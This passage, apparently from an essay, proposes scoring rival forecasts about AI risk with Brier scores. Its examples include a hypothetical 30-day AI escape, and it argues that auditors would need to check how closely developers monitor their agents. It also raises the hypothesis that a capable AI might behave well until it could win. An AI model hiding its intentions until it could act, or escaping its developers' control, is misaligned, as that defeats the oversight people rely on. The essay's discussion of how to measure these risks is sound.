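Each camp should also give probabilities for the other's forecasts. Suppose a believer puts the chance of the 30-day escape at 40 per cent and a sceptic at 3 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the believer's Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.0009 (lower is better). If it does, the scores are 0.36 and 0.94. One result proves little, but results from a few dozen questions on several separate mechanisms would begin to show which camp's picture of AI is more accurate.

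A forecast of the number of incidents would be useless, because the number will grow as more people use agents. If incidents rise tenfold while agents do twenty times as much work, the rate has halved. The reported rate also depends on how closely developers monitor their agents. OpenAI now monitors its agents more closely than it did in the spring, so it may report more cases even if its agents behave better. Outside auditors would therefore have to check the monitoring as well as the incidents, which the harms critics and most people worried about catastrophe already want.

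The harms critics would lose little by taking part, though they may object that doing so gives speculation a respectability it hasn't earned. If they are right, the early signs will not appear and their opponents' forecasts will score badly.

Some people who forecast catastrophe will object, more seriously, that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it could win, so a falling incident rate might only mean that agents had learned to wait. They could be right, but if they would not have counted a year with few incidents against their forecast for that reason, they need to explain why the incidents of 2026 should count in its favour.
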